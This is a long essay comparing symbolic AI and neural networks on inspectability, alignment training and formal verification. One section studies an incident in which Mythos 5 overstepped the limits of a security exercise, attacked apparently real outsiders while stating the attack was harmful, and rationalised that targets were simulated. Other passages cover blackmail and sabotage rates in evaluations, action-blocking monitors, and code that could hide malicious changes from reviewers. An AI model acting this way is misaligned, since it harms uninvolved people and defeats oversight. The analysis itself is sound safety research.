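Anthropic describes the values, character and ethical framework it wants its Claude models to have in a 20,000-word constitution. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss it in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. People can read the constitution, as they can a utility table. But a planner looks up its table every time it compares two actions, whereas the constitution works by changing the network's weights during training, and nobody can point to the weights that hold a given sentence.

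*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of the training. The network first trains on documents, written by language models, that discuss the constitution or tell stories about AIs that behave well. It then trains on example conversations that follow the constitution. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour in a wide range of situations.

To find out which kinds of training carry over to new situations, they tested models on fictional dilemmas. In each one, the model could reach its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, with the amount of text in tokens (words or parts of words):

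| Training conversations | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct helped much less than examples that explained it. The result for advice is the most surprising, because in those conversations the model only discusses a dilemma that a user faces, while in the test it has to act. The quality of the explanations also mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the rate rose to 19%. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour.

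Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories, had a similar effect. It cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements of this kind also lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical training on good behaviour can adopt different values, depending on which written specification they were trained on beforehand. The examples alone evidently did not determine the values, much as the survey of sleep and mood did not determine the direction of the arrows.

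These are stronger signs of generalisation than anything GenEth's ethicists could show, since most of their test questions were also training cases. But Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on older or smaller models, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards. Lindsey, writing seven months later at the same company, is less hopeful, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious method, training on cases like the test, improved the test score but not the results of the broader audit. Their better methods carried over from advice to short dilemmas, but this does not show whether they would carry over to a difficult task that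 lasts many hours.

### Barnett's argument that models can already state human values

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of the alignment problem easier than earlier writers expected. Those writers had stressed how hard it would be to write a function that scores outcomes as people would. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could read a description of an outcome and judge it about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Developers can ask such a model to judge any outcome, so they have something close to the function those writers thought would be hard to write.

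The disk program's designers had to think of the family photographs in advance, but a language model can answer that most people would be upset to lose them even if nobody wrote an entry for photographs. Its answers about what people want cover more situations than any hand-written goal has.

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values. They think the hard part is making it act on those values, because a system can predict exactly what people would object to and do it anyway. Barnett had anticipated this reply. His argument was about whether people now have a usable statement of what they value, and he did not claim that a model would act on its own verdicts. Even this narrower claim is open to a further objection. If a planner uses a language model's verdicts as its score, a strong enough search may find plans that the model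 rates highly by mistake, just as the planner with an explicit utility function found the photographs.

### Models that act against their own answers

If understanding a value is different from being moved by it, a model may judge an action correctly when asked and still carry it out. Researchers could check this after an incident in July 2026 during security tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to attack people uninvolved in the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

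*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. On a long task, a model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

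With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in conditions where they answered that this would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be being tested.

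Anthropic found the same mismatch in its own incident. At one point in the transcript, stronger evidence that the target was real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge this in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it went beyond the limits of the exercise in about 45% of runs either way.

This strongly supports the reply to Barnett, because a model's answers about right and wrong did not predict what it would do in the middle of a task. But the values the models could state still had some effect on their behaviour. When Anthropic added an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 always dropped its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it at once in 90% of runs if the reminder came immediately before the next action, and in 40% if it came three steps earlier. Claude Opus 4.7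 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The evidence is consistent with Mythos 5 having learned to avoid harming outsiders, but having learned more strongly to finish its tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that whenever the model gave a clearly invalid argument about the target, the argument supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but note that their evidence about the causes is indirect because they lack information about the training.

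A symbolic planner would not have failed in quite this way. A constraint against touching any system outside a stated list is as binding at the thousandth step as at the first. But a constraint against harming "real" systems would depend on how the planner decided what was real. If that symbol were wrongly grounded, the planner would have carried out the same attack, and investigators would have found no inconsistency.

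The incidents also suggest a use for Barnett's observation. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the evidence correctly, so a separate model can judge an action better than the model about to take it. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

It is hard to tell whether newer models are better aligned. In 100 simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 carried an attack to its last stage in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fabricated, and GPT-5.5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles. Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to recognise an alignment test. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that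 most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones. The incidents do not refute his view of current models in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, but they show how quickly a model's good behaviour can break down during a long task.

### The two kinds of system side by side

On inspectability, the older systems are better at the level of ability they reached, mainly because their records of a decision are complete:

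| What an inspector wants | Older systems | Neural networks | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step from input to answer | Available for rules and graphs, though often too long to follow | Partial accounts of some answers | Older |
| The meaning of one part | Clear if a person chose the part, otherwise a matter for study | A matter for study, with experiments to check the label | Older, for parts that people chose |
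| A plain-English answer about the system's reasons | Only what designers prepared | Available on any subject, but sometimes misleading | Neural networks, if someone checks the answers |
| Success in finding a hidden fault, for equal ability | Unknown | Unknown | Not measured |

On goals, each kind of system is strong where the other is weak:

| What a designer wants | Older systems | Neural networks | Which is better |
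|---|---|---|---|
| To change one preference and nothing else | Edit one number or rule | Retrain, then test for side effects | Older |
| To cover situations that nobody listed | Usually impossible | Often possible | Neural networks |
| To enforce a limit throughout a long task | Reliable if the symbols are well grounded | Unreliable without outside checks | Older, for limits that need no perception |
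| Fewer failures to pursue the intended goal, for equal ability | Unknown | Unknown | Not measured |

Some of the missing measurements don't require an older system as capable as a language model. For example, researchers could plant the same fault in a rule set, a Bayesian network and a small neural network that perform one task equally well, and time how long inspectors take to find it.

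## Why the older methods fell behind

Such an experiment could use only small tasks. The fifth premise of the argument for older methods is that a rule set or a Bayesian network could have been built to do what a language model does. Each of the four approaches met its own obstacle. Some of these obstacles have since shrunk considerably, and readable models have kept up with deep learning on some kinds of data.

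### Too many candidate rules

An ILP system has to find its rules among all those it could build from the user's predicates, and Cropper and Morel give a formula for how many there are. Suppose the user supplies 10 predicates that each relate two things, as father(X,Y) does, and allows four variables. Either place in a predicate can hold any of the four, so there are 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 possible conditions. If every rule has the same conclusion, such as grandparent(X,Y), the numbers are:

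- rules with three different conditions: (160 × 159 × 158) / 6 = 669,920
- programs made of four such rules: about 8 × 10²¹

A computer that tested a billion programs a second would need about 270,000 years to try them all. Doubling the predicates to 20 would multiply the number of programs by about 4,000, because each program contains 12 conditions and each condition would have twice as many choices. So background knowledge that turns out not to matter still makes the search much longer.

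A neural network with a million weights has far more possible settings than this, but gradient descent does not try them one by one. The error changes smoothly as a weight changes, so gradient descent can calculate which way to move every weight at once. This calculation is not possible with rules, because a program with one wrong condition may fail every example, and its score does not show which condition to change.

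Popper avoids some of this by learning from each failure. Two newer methods let it skip many candidates entirely. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2026) describes Shrinker, which uses the background knowledge to find pointless rules before learning starts. For instance, a rule that requires a number to be both odd and even can never apply, and a rule that requires it to be odd and an integer is longer than necessary, because every odd number is an integer. After 10 seconds of this preprocessing, Popper learned faster on 178 of 419 tasks, by 81% on average, and slower on 18. On one game-playing task, learning time fell from 6.5 hours to one second.

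The other method deals with duplicates. Two rules may differ only in which variable has which name, and a learner that tests both wastes its time. In their work on symmetry breaking, Cropper and colleagues made Popper skip many such duplicates. On one task, they varied how many variables a rule could have and measured the time spent generating candidates:

| Variables allowed | Without the method | With it |
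|---|---|---|
| 7 | 125 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 1,411 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 9 | over an hour (the limit) | 17 seconds |

These are large gains, but the second method sped up learning on only 128 of 449 tasks and slowed it on 12. Many of the tasks were also small, such as learning how scoring works in rock, paper, scissors. The time Shrinker needs for a complete search still rises exponentially with the length of the rules it examines. A language model could guide the search by suggesting promising rules, as in *ALBI* (2026), but ILP is a very long way from learning the hundreds of thousands of rules that a general-purpose system might need.

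### Graphs that take too long to answer

A correct graphical model is useless if nobody can calculate anything from it. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so no method is efficient for every network unless P = NP. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that inference is hard because a network can encode a logical puzzle.

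A school might need to fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. This problem can be written as a network in which each exam is a node with three equally likely values, one per slot. For every two exams that share a student, another node is true if their slots differ, and a chain of nodes checks whether all of these are true. The last node in the chain has a probability above zero of being true only if a timetable without clashes exists. Anyone who could always calculate that probability quickly could therefore solve every timetabling problem of this kind quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

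Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is also NP-hard to guarantee an approximate answer close to the true probability. According to the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, this holds for any guaranteed error below 0.5. Answering "0.5" to every question already guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so an efficient method cannot guarantee a smaller error on difficult networks.

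These results concern the worst case. In practice, the computation required depends mainly on how the variables connect. If 900 yes-or-no variables form a chain, each linked to the next, a program can work along it two variables at a time, with four numbers per step, or about 3,600 in all. If the same variables form a 30 by 30 square, each linked to its neighbours, the program must at some point handle at least 31 variables jointly, whatever order it follows, and that takes about two billion numbers.

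The graph's treewidth is one less than the size of that largest group under the best possible order. The standard exact method's running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the size of the network. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no other method could be efficient on arbitrary networks of large treewidth, assuming that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. Designers therefore try to give each variable few parents. That also makes the graph easier to read, but if the real dependencies are dense, a designer who leaves out links for speed gets wrong answers. QMR-DT kept its 40,740 links, and exact calculation for its difficult cases would have taken decades.

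Dagum and Luby later partly solved this problem with an efficient randomised approximation for networks whose probabilities are not too extreme. The sprinkler example does not meet this condition, because rain or the sprinkler makes wet ground certain. Huggins concludes that determinism is the main obstacle to efficient approximation. This is a problem for inspectability, because firm rules are the part of a model that people find easiest to follow.

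A neural network takes about the same time for every input because the calculation passes through its layers once. But it answers only the kind of question it was trained to answer. A language model quickly gives a probability for the next word, but it would have to sum over every possible middle to calculate exactly how likely a story is to begin with rain, given that it ends with a flood. So graphical models need more computation partly because they can answer kinds of questions that neural networks can't.

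### Cases that need adapting

In *Remembering to Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) point out that retrieval in a case-based system slows down as its library grows, until the added search time can outweigh the benefit of more cases. Deleting cases restores speed but may remove the only precedent for some kind of problem. Retrieval is much less of an obstacle now, because modern search software can find similar items among billions in a fraction of a second.

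Adaptation remains difficult because it depends on knowledge of the subject. In *Case Base Mining for Adaptation Knowledge Acquisition*, d'Aquin, Badra and colleagues describe CABAMAKA, a program that looks for this knowledge in the differences between stored cases, and test it on breast cancer treatment. If patients who differ in some respect regularly receive treatments that differ in a corresponding way, that pattern may be a rule for adapting one treatment into another. But a library of 1,000 cases has almost half a million pairs to compare, and many of the patterns in them will be coincidences.

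Retrieval can also make adaptation harder than necessary. The review *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning* notes that the most similar case may not be the easiest to adapt. For example, a cook whose guest is allergic to nuts might find that the most similar recipe has ground almonds throughout, while a less similar one has nuts only on top.

A method that needs separate knowledge to adapt each kind of solution works well when old solutions nearly fit, as in printer repair, but it is a poor starting point for tasks like writing or conversation, where almost every answer is new.

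### Sums over every combination of concepts

A neuro-symbolic system such as DeepProbLog has to calculate a sum that can double in length with each additional yes-or-no concept. The driving task had 21 concepts, and 50 would give about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of yes and no. The system also has to repeat the calculation for every training example, while an ordinary network computes the answer directly from the image.

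Some rules have a shortcut. If a system reads two handwritten 15-digit numbers and adds them, there are 10³⁰ possible readings. But each column affects the next only through the carry, so the system can work one column at a time. Each column has 100 possible pairs of digits and two possible carries, which makes 200 combinations, or 3,000 for all 15 columns. This works for the same reason as the chain of 900 variables. Rules in which every part interacts with every other part may have no such shortcut.

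### Forty years of Cyc

All these methods try to learn from data. Doug Lenat's Cyc was the major attempt to write the knowledge down instead. It started in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas and moved to a company, Cycorp, in 1994. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would be able to read and learn the rest by itself. In 1986, he estimated that it would need about 250,000 rules.

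Cyc now has roughly a hundred times as many statements, but it never became able to take over its own learning. Yuxi Liu, who wrote a history of the project in 2025, puts the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about seven dollars a statement. Cyc had paying users, including US intelligence agencies and the Cleveland Clinic, where it helped researchers query patient records. But it produced few results on public tests that would let outsiders compare it with other systems.

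Project Halo, in 2003, was an exception. Cycorp and two other teams encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook so that their programs could answer questions from an advanced school exam. The best programs scored roughly high enough to pass. The work cost around $10,000 a page.

General logical reasoning over millions of statements is also extremely slow, so Cycorp's engineers kept adding special-purpose reasoning modules to Cyc for common kinds of problem. Cyc had 20 of these modules in 1994 and more than 1,000 by 2017. Each statement was still readable, but predicting Cyc's conclusions would also have required knowing which modules would run.

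Cyc is strong evidence that writing down enough common sense by hand is unaffordable. It is much weaker evidence against ILP or learned graphs, which are meant to avoid that labour. Language models can now also write common-sense statements cheaply, but that would not make reasoning with those statements any faster.

### Speech and images

Neural networks first clearly overtook the alternatives in tasks that start from raw recordings. Before 2011, the leading speech recognisers were graphical models called hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the sounds the speaker is making. Each state has a set of bell curves describing what a microphone would record. Researchers at Microsoft kept the chain but replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network. Trained on 309 hours of telephone conversation, the new system got 18.5% of words wrong, compared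 with 27.4% for the old one. The old method needed about 2,000 hours of speech to reach 18.6%.

This first success therefore came from a hybrid, in which a network did the perception and a graphical model put the results in order. Developers later found that a network could do the whole job. By 2016, Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8% on the same kind of recording, close to the 5.9% rate of professional transcribers.

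For images, the turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each. A neural network called AlexNet missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Three years later, the best network's error rate was 3.6%, lower than the estimated rate of about 5% for a trained person.

The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet contest fed hand-designed image measurements into a statistical classifier. It used no logical rules and adapted no past cases. Inductive logic programming and case-based reasoning were never serious contenders here, because they need somebody to turn the pixels into facts or features first. The contests showed that neural networks could learn this step, which every symbolic method had left to people, but not that networks were better at reasoning. Money and researchers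 then moved quickly to neural networks.

### Was the outcome bound to happen?

In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers build in what they know about the subject, which helps at first. Then computers get faster, and a more general method that can use the extra computation wins by a wide margin. Sutton argues that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computation increases.

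This is a fair summary of Cyc, but it fits the other methods less well. Sutton's winners include Deep Blue, because it relied on massive search, and the hidden Markov models that beat hand-written rules for speech in the 1970s. ILP consists of search and learning too. The lesson counts against knowledge that people supply, and against symbols only if symbolic learners gain less from additional computation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also objected that the winning vision networks contain much human design, such as the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

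Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues instead that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Neural networks needed huge numbers of multiplications, and chips designed for video games happened to be very good at them. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned, among other things, to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with a few machines that had graphics chips.

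ILP was less suited to graphics chips. Its learners test one candidate and use the result to decide what to try next, which is hard to split into thousands of identical multiplications. The Popper experiments described above ran each task on a single core. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) notes that earlier ILP systems could not use graphics chips to learn at scale in the way neural networks do. ILP can become very fast when researchers recast the problem to suit the chips. The network in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) proposes rules in less than 12 thousandths of a second, even with 512 possible facts to choose from.

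But symbolic AI once had its own hardware. In the 1980s, several companies sold computers designed to run Lisp, the main language of symbolic AI, and from 1982 Japan's government spent a decade developing parallel machines for logic programming. Neither effort led to a breakthrough. This is weak evidence about ILP, which hardly existed at the time. The growth in the number of possible programs is stronger evidence. Going from 10 predicates to 20 multiplies the number of four-rule programs by 4,000, so even a chip a thousand times faster would not let an exhaustive learner make that step. Better hardware would have helped ILP, but only together with methods that avoid most of the search.

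### A test with graphical models on modern chips

Probabilistic circuits are a better test of the hardware explanation, because they are close relatives of graphical models and researchers do train them on graphics chips. A circuit calculates probabilities using only sums and products, arranged to give exact answers to many kinds of question in a reasonable time. If hardware were the whole explanation, these circuits should have caught up with deep learning.

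The older methods have improved a lot. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) replaces the large tables in a hidden Markov model with sparser ones. For a model with about 260,000 hidden states, this cuts the memory needed for training from 288 gigabytes to 65. The paper measures performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has left at each step. On a collection of a billion words, the sparser design lowered perplexity from 321 to 190, but a neural model of a different kind reached 40 or less.

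Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, found two causes of the remaining gap. One is how circuits combine evidence. A circuit predicts the next word by averaging a stock of fixed distributions, and an average can never be more confident than its most confident member. If two clues each give a word a probability of 0.8, their average is still 0.8. A transformer adds up scores before it converts them to probabilities, so two independent clues with odds of 4 to 1 (a probability of 0.8) can combine into odds of 16 to 1, or about 0.94. When Zhao and colleagues gave a hidden Markov model this kind of output, it did about as well as a small transformer on one standard collection of text, but a gap remained on a larger collection. The modified model also lost the structure that had let it compute exact answers efficiently.

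The other cause is that a circuit fixes in advance which parts of the input it will combine. A transformer works this out afresh for each text. Zhao and colleagues built two artificial datasets, one in which each item depended on a nearby one and one in which it depended on a distant one. They then trained circuits laid out for each pattern. The table gives the prediction error, for which lower is better:

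| Data | Circuit for nearby links | Circuit for distant links | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby links | 3.16 | 6.28 | 3.02 |
| Distant links | 6.30 | 3.14 | 3.02 |

A circuit nearly matched the transformer when it had the right layout and did very badly when it had the wrong one. Real language contains both patterns at once, but combining several layouts barely helped on real text. Zhao and colleagues proved that a broader class of circuits can represent some things that single-layout circuits can't at a practical size, but nobody yet knows how to train that class well.

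This finding matters for inspectability because a fixed layout also lets a reader of a Bayesian network see which quantities depend on which. If good performance requires flexible connections, the older models were readable partly because of a restriction that held them back. But the evidence for this requirement is still thin. When the researchers forced transformers to use a fixed layout on real text, the error rose only from 3.818 to 3.827 or 3.871, depending on the layout.

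The older methods therefore seem to have fallen behind partly because of their own limits. Exact reasoning over densely connected knowledge takes a lot of computation on any chip, and nobody has found a way to search for large symbolic programs that works as well as gradient descent does for weights. Hardware and investment also made the gap wider than it had to be, and most of the older methods have become far more efficient since researchers gave them up as a route to general AI. The fifth premise is unproven, and the evidence is mostly against it for systems that must handle language and images.

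### Where readable models keep up

The premise does much better for tables of data whose columns already have meanings, such as age, income or blood pressure. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that on many problems of this kind, complex models are no more accurate than simple ones, so there is no excuse for using opaque models in high-stakes decisions. Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and may draw on more than 100 pieces of information. A learning program found a short list of rules that was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

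1. a man aged 18 to 20, or
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
3. of any age with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. A reader can see that the first rule treats men and women differently and object to it, which is impossible with a secret formula.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results elsewhere. For many datasets, a huge number of models fit about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely at least one is simple. This is most plausible when the outcome is hard to predict. If most of what decides the outcome is missing from the data, a more complicated model has nothing more to learn. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and earlier convictions was right about 67%.

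The accuracy gap has not disappeared, however. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* still treats the accuracy of large collections of decision trees, which nobody can read as a whole, as the ceiling for readable rules. Neural networks used to trail these tree collections on tables, but in 2025 TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat them on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. This does not refute Rudin's claim that a readable model often comes close enough, which a bank or hospital can test on its own data. But her claim applies to tables, where people have already given each column a meaning, and does not extend to photographs or text, where the individual inputs have no useful meaning.

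### Safety that came from weakness

The older systems' good record partly reflects their limited capability. No ILP program has broken into a company's computers because none was able to. Deep Blue never looked for ways to win outside the chessboard because it had no representation of anything else. A rule-based system that could write software and plan for days would lose this protection, and its explicit goals could still go wrong in the same ways. One of these problems soon appeared in EURISKO, one of the few older systems with real freedom to change itself.

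Even if some readable method turned out to be safer at high capability, developers might not use it. The treaty organisation's analysts are adopting NET-VISA because it finds more earthquakes and explosions than the old software, and they give up nothing to get its readability. It would be much harder to persuade people to adopt a general-purpose system that was safer but a few years behind. Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time a developer gives up by choosing the safer design. This tax can be large, as it is with the extra computing that OpenAI's sparse networks need.

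A developer that gives up a lot of performance to use the safer method loses ground to competitors that do not, so the method would need an agreement between developers or a law that binds them all. Lending is a modest precedent. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, which gives them a motive to keep scoring formulas they can explain. Lenders can tolerate the rule because readable formulas predict loan defaults almost as well as opaque ones. A similar rule for language models would today mean giving up most of what they can do, and it would have to hold across countries as well as companies. Research that narrows the performance gap would therefore be useful even if the older methods never caught up, because governments and companies are more likely to accept a small loss than a large one.

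## Using neural networks to build readable systems

Cyc's engineers spent 2,000 person-years writing statements in logic, and every ILP system in the trials with people needed an expert to choose its predicates. Language models can now do much of this work. Developers could therefore use a neural network that nobody can read to build rules, programs or proofs that people can read, or at least check.

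Models can already write software on a useful scale. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The testers estimated that the job would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The harder problem is how people can trust what a model has written.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

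Mathematics has the clearest solution. A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program that confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its core is small enough for specialists to examine closely. If the checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a neural network found it.

Take Euclid's theorem that the primes never run out. One formal version is:

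For every whole number N there is a p such that p > N **and** p is prime.

To prove it, multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to N, add 1, and let p be the result's smallest divisor above 1. This p is prime, because any smaller divisor of p above 1 would also divide the result. It is larger than N, because dividing the result by any number from 2 to N leaves a remainder of 1. If N is 5, for example, the result is 121 and p is 11. If a network wrote instead that the result itself is always prime, the checker would reject that step, since 121 is 11 × 11.

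Now suppose that whoever wrote the formal statement made a small slip:

For every whole number N there is a p such that **if** p > N **then** p is prime.

This can be proved in one line by choosing p = 0. Zero is never larger than N, so the "if" part is never true and the statement holds. The checker would correctly accept the proof, even though it has nothing to do with primes. A person therefore still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses to confirm that it means what they intended. They can skip the proof, which is usually far longer.

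The same method works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction.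 The attempt also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

Those proofs cover code for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. The x86 processors in most PCs and servers are harder to describe formally. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that AI models, guided by experts, produced a machine-checked proof of everything an x86 program does. Both projects verified the compiled instructions that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated them from source code.

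These results weaken the argument from size. Once a checker has accepted a proof about a program, people have to read only the specification, however large the program is. But the proof covers only what the specification states. A library that ignored its input and returned nothing would also satisfy a specification that it never crash, much as the program-repair system passed its test by returning an empty list. Anthropic's project included a more demanding proof, that compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its data format, but few programs have such an exact standard.

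Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but others in the field have similar reservations. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but gains little confidence in a system from hearing it called formally verified. The need for a formal specification is a severe limit for alignment, because a goal like "give the user honest advice" is much harder to state formally than a rule like "never change a file outside this folder".

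### An AI written as ordinary code

A 2024 proposal called constructability would use models to write the AI system itself as plain code. Developers begin with a simple program, which may include a few small neural networks for jobs like recognising shapes. When the program fails at something, a language model proposes a change to the code as a programmer would, whereas gradient descent makes adjustments without any stated reason. Automatic tests, simulations, and human and machine reviewers then check the change before it can be accepted.

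The proposers' best precedent is the chess program Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020. It gained more than 700 points on the Elo scale of playing strength through this kind of step-by-step revision, while its code stayed about the same length. A player rated 700 points above an opponent should score about 98% against them. But Stockfish's developers then added a neural network to judge positions because it made the program even stronger.

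The proposers also built a small prototype that decides whether a photograph shows a certain kind of flower. They used a language model to help write a diagram of how parts make up the whole, for instance that petals around a central disk form a flower head. They then trained small neural networks to detect the parts. The system was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, and an ordinary network of similar size scored 92%. The diagram was readable, but the detectors were still neural networks, so the prototype is weak evidence that plain code could replace a large network.

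The code for a general system would also be long. The proposers imagine someone who learns one new concept every minute for 20 years, which comes to about 10 million concepts. At 10 lines of code per concept, the program would have 100 million lines, roughly the size of Apple's macOS. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than nine years.

Code is also harder to check when its author may be untrustworthy. Programmers have held contests to write code that looks innocent but does something malicious, and the best entries pass for honest mistakes. A capable model could do the same, perhaps by spreading the harmful behaviour over several changes that each look fine. One defence is to restrict what kind of code the model may write. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has similar rules for its critical software, where nearly every loop must have a checkable limit. But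 such rules don't show whether a program that looks correct serves the wrong goal.

The proposers share part of this worry, since they think a fully autonomous general AI would be too dangerous even if people could read it. They prefer many narrow programs that each do one job, such as washing dishes. Reviewers could then remove dangerous skills before anyone ran the code. The model that writes the programs would still be an opaque network, and its developers would have to keep it confined.

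### Proofs about what a system does in the world

Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, extends proofs about programs to cover the programs' effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right, so the system can be a neural network that nobody understands.

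Suppose a neural network keeps an electricity grid close to its target frequency. The world model states that changes in demand push the frequency off by at most 0.1 hertz each second. The specification is that the frequency must never be more than 0.2 hertz from the target. If someone can prove that the network always removes at least half of the existing error each second, then an error of at most 0.2 hertz now will be at most

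0.2 / 2 + 0.1 = 0.2

a second later. A grid that starts within the limit therefore stays within it forever. This takes one line here, but a real grid has thousands of interacting quantities, and finding a bound that works for all of them is very hard. Checking a proposed bound is much easier. Ammann wants AI to do the searching while the checker stays "small and trusted".

The main objection is that the world model may be wrong. If a power station fails and pushes the frequency off by 0.3 hertz, the error can reach 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 hertz. The grid then exceeds the limit even though every step of the proof is correct. The programme partly addresses this by comparing incoming measurements with the world model while the system runs. A monitor would detect a push larger than 0.1 hertz and could switch to a backup, but only after the assumption had failed.

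Specifications are also hard to write. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. An engineer can define harm to a grid in hertz, but a system that advises patients would need a definition of harm to a person, which Weld and Etzioni left open in their work on planners 30 years earlier. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so the programme includes research on how those affected could decide this together.

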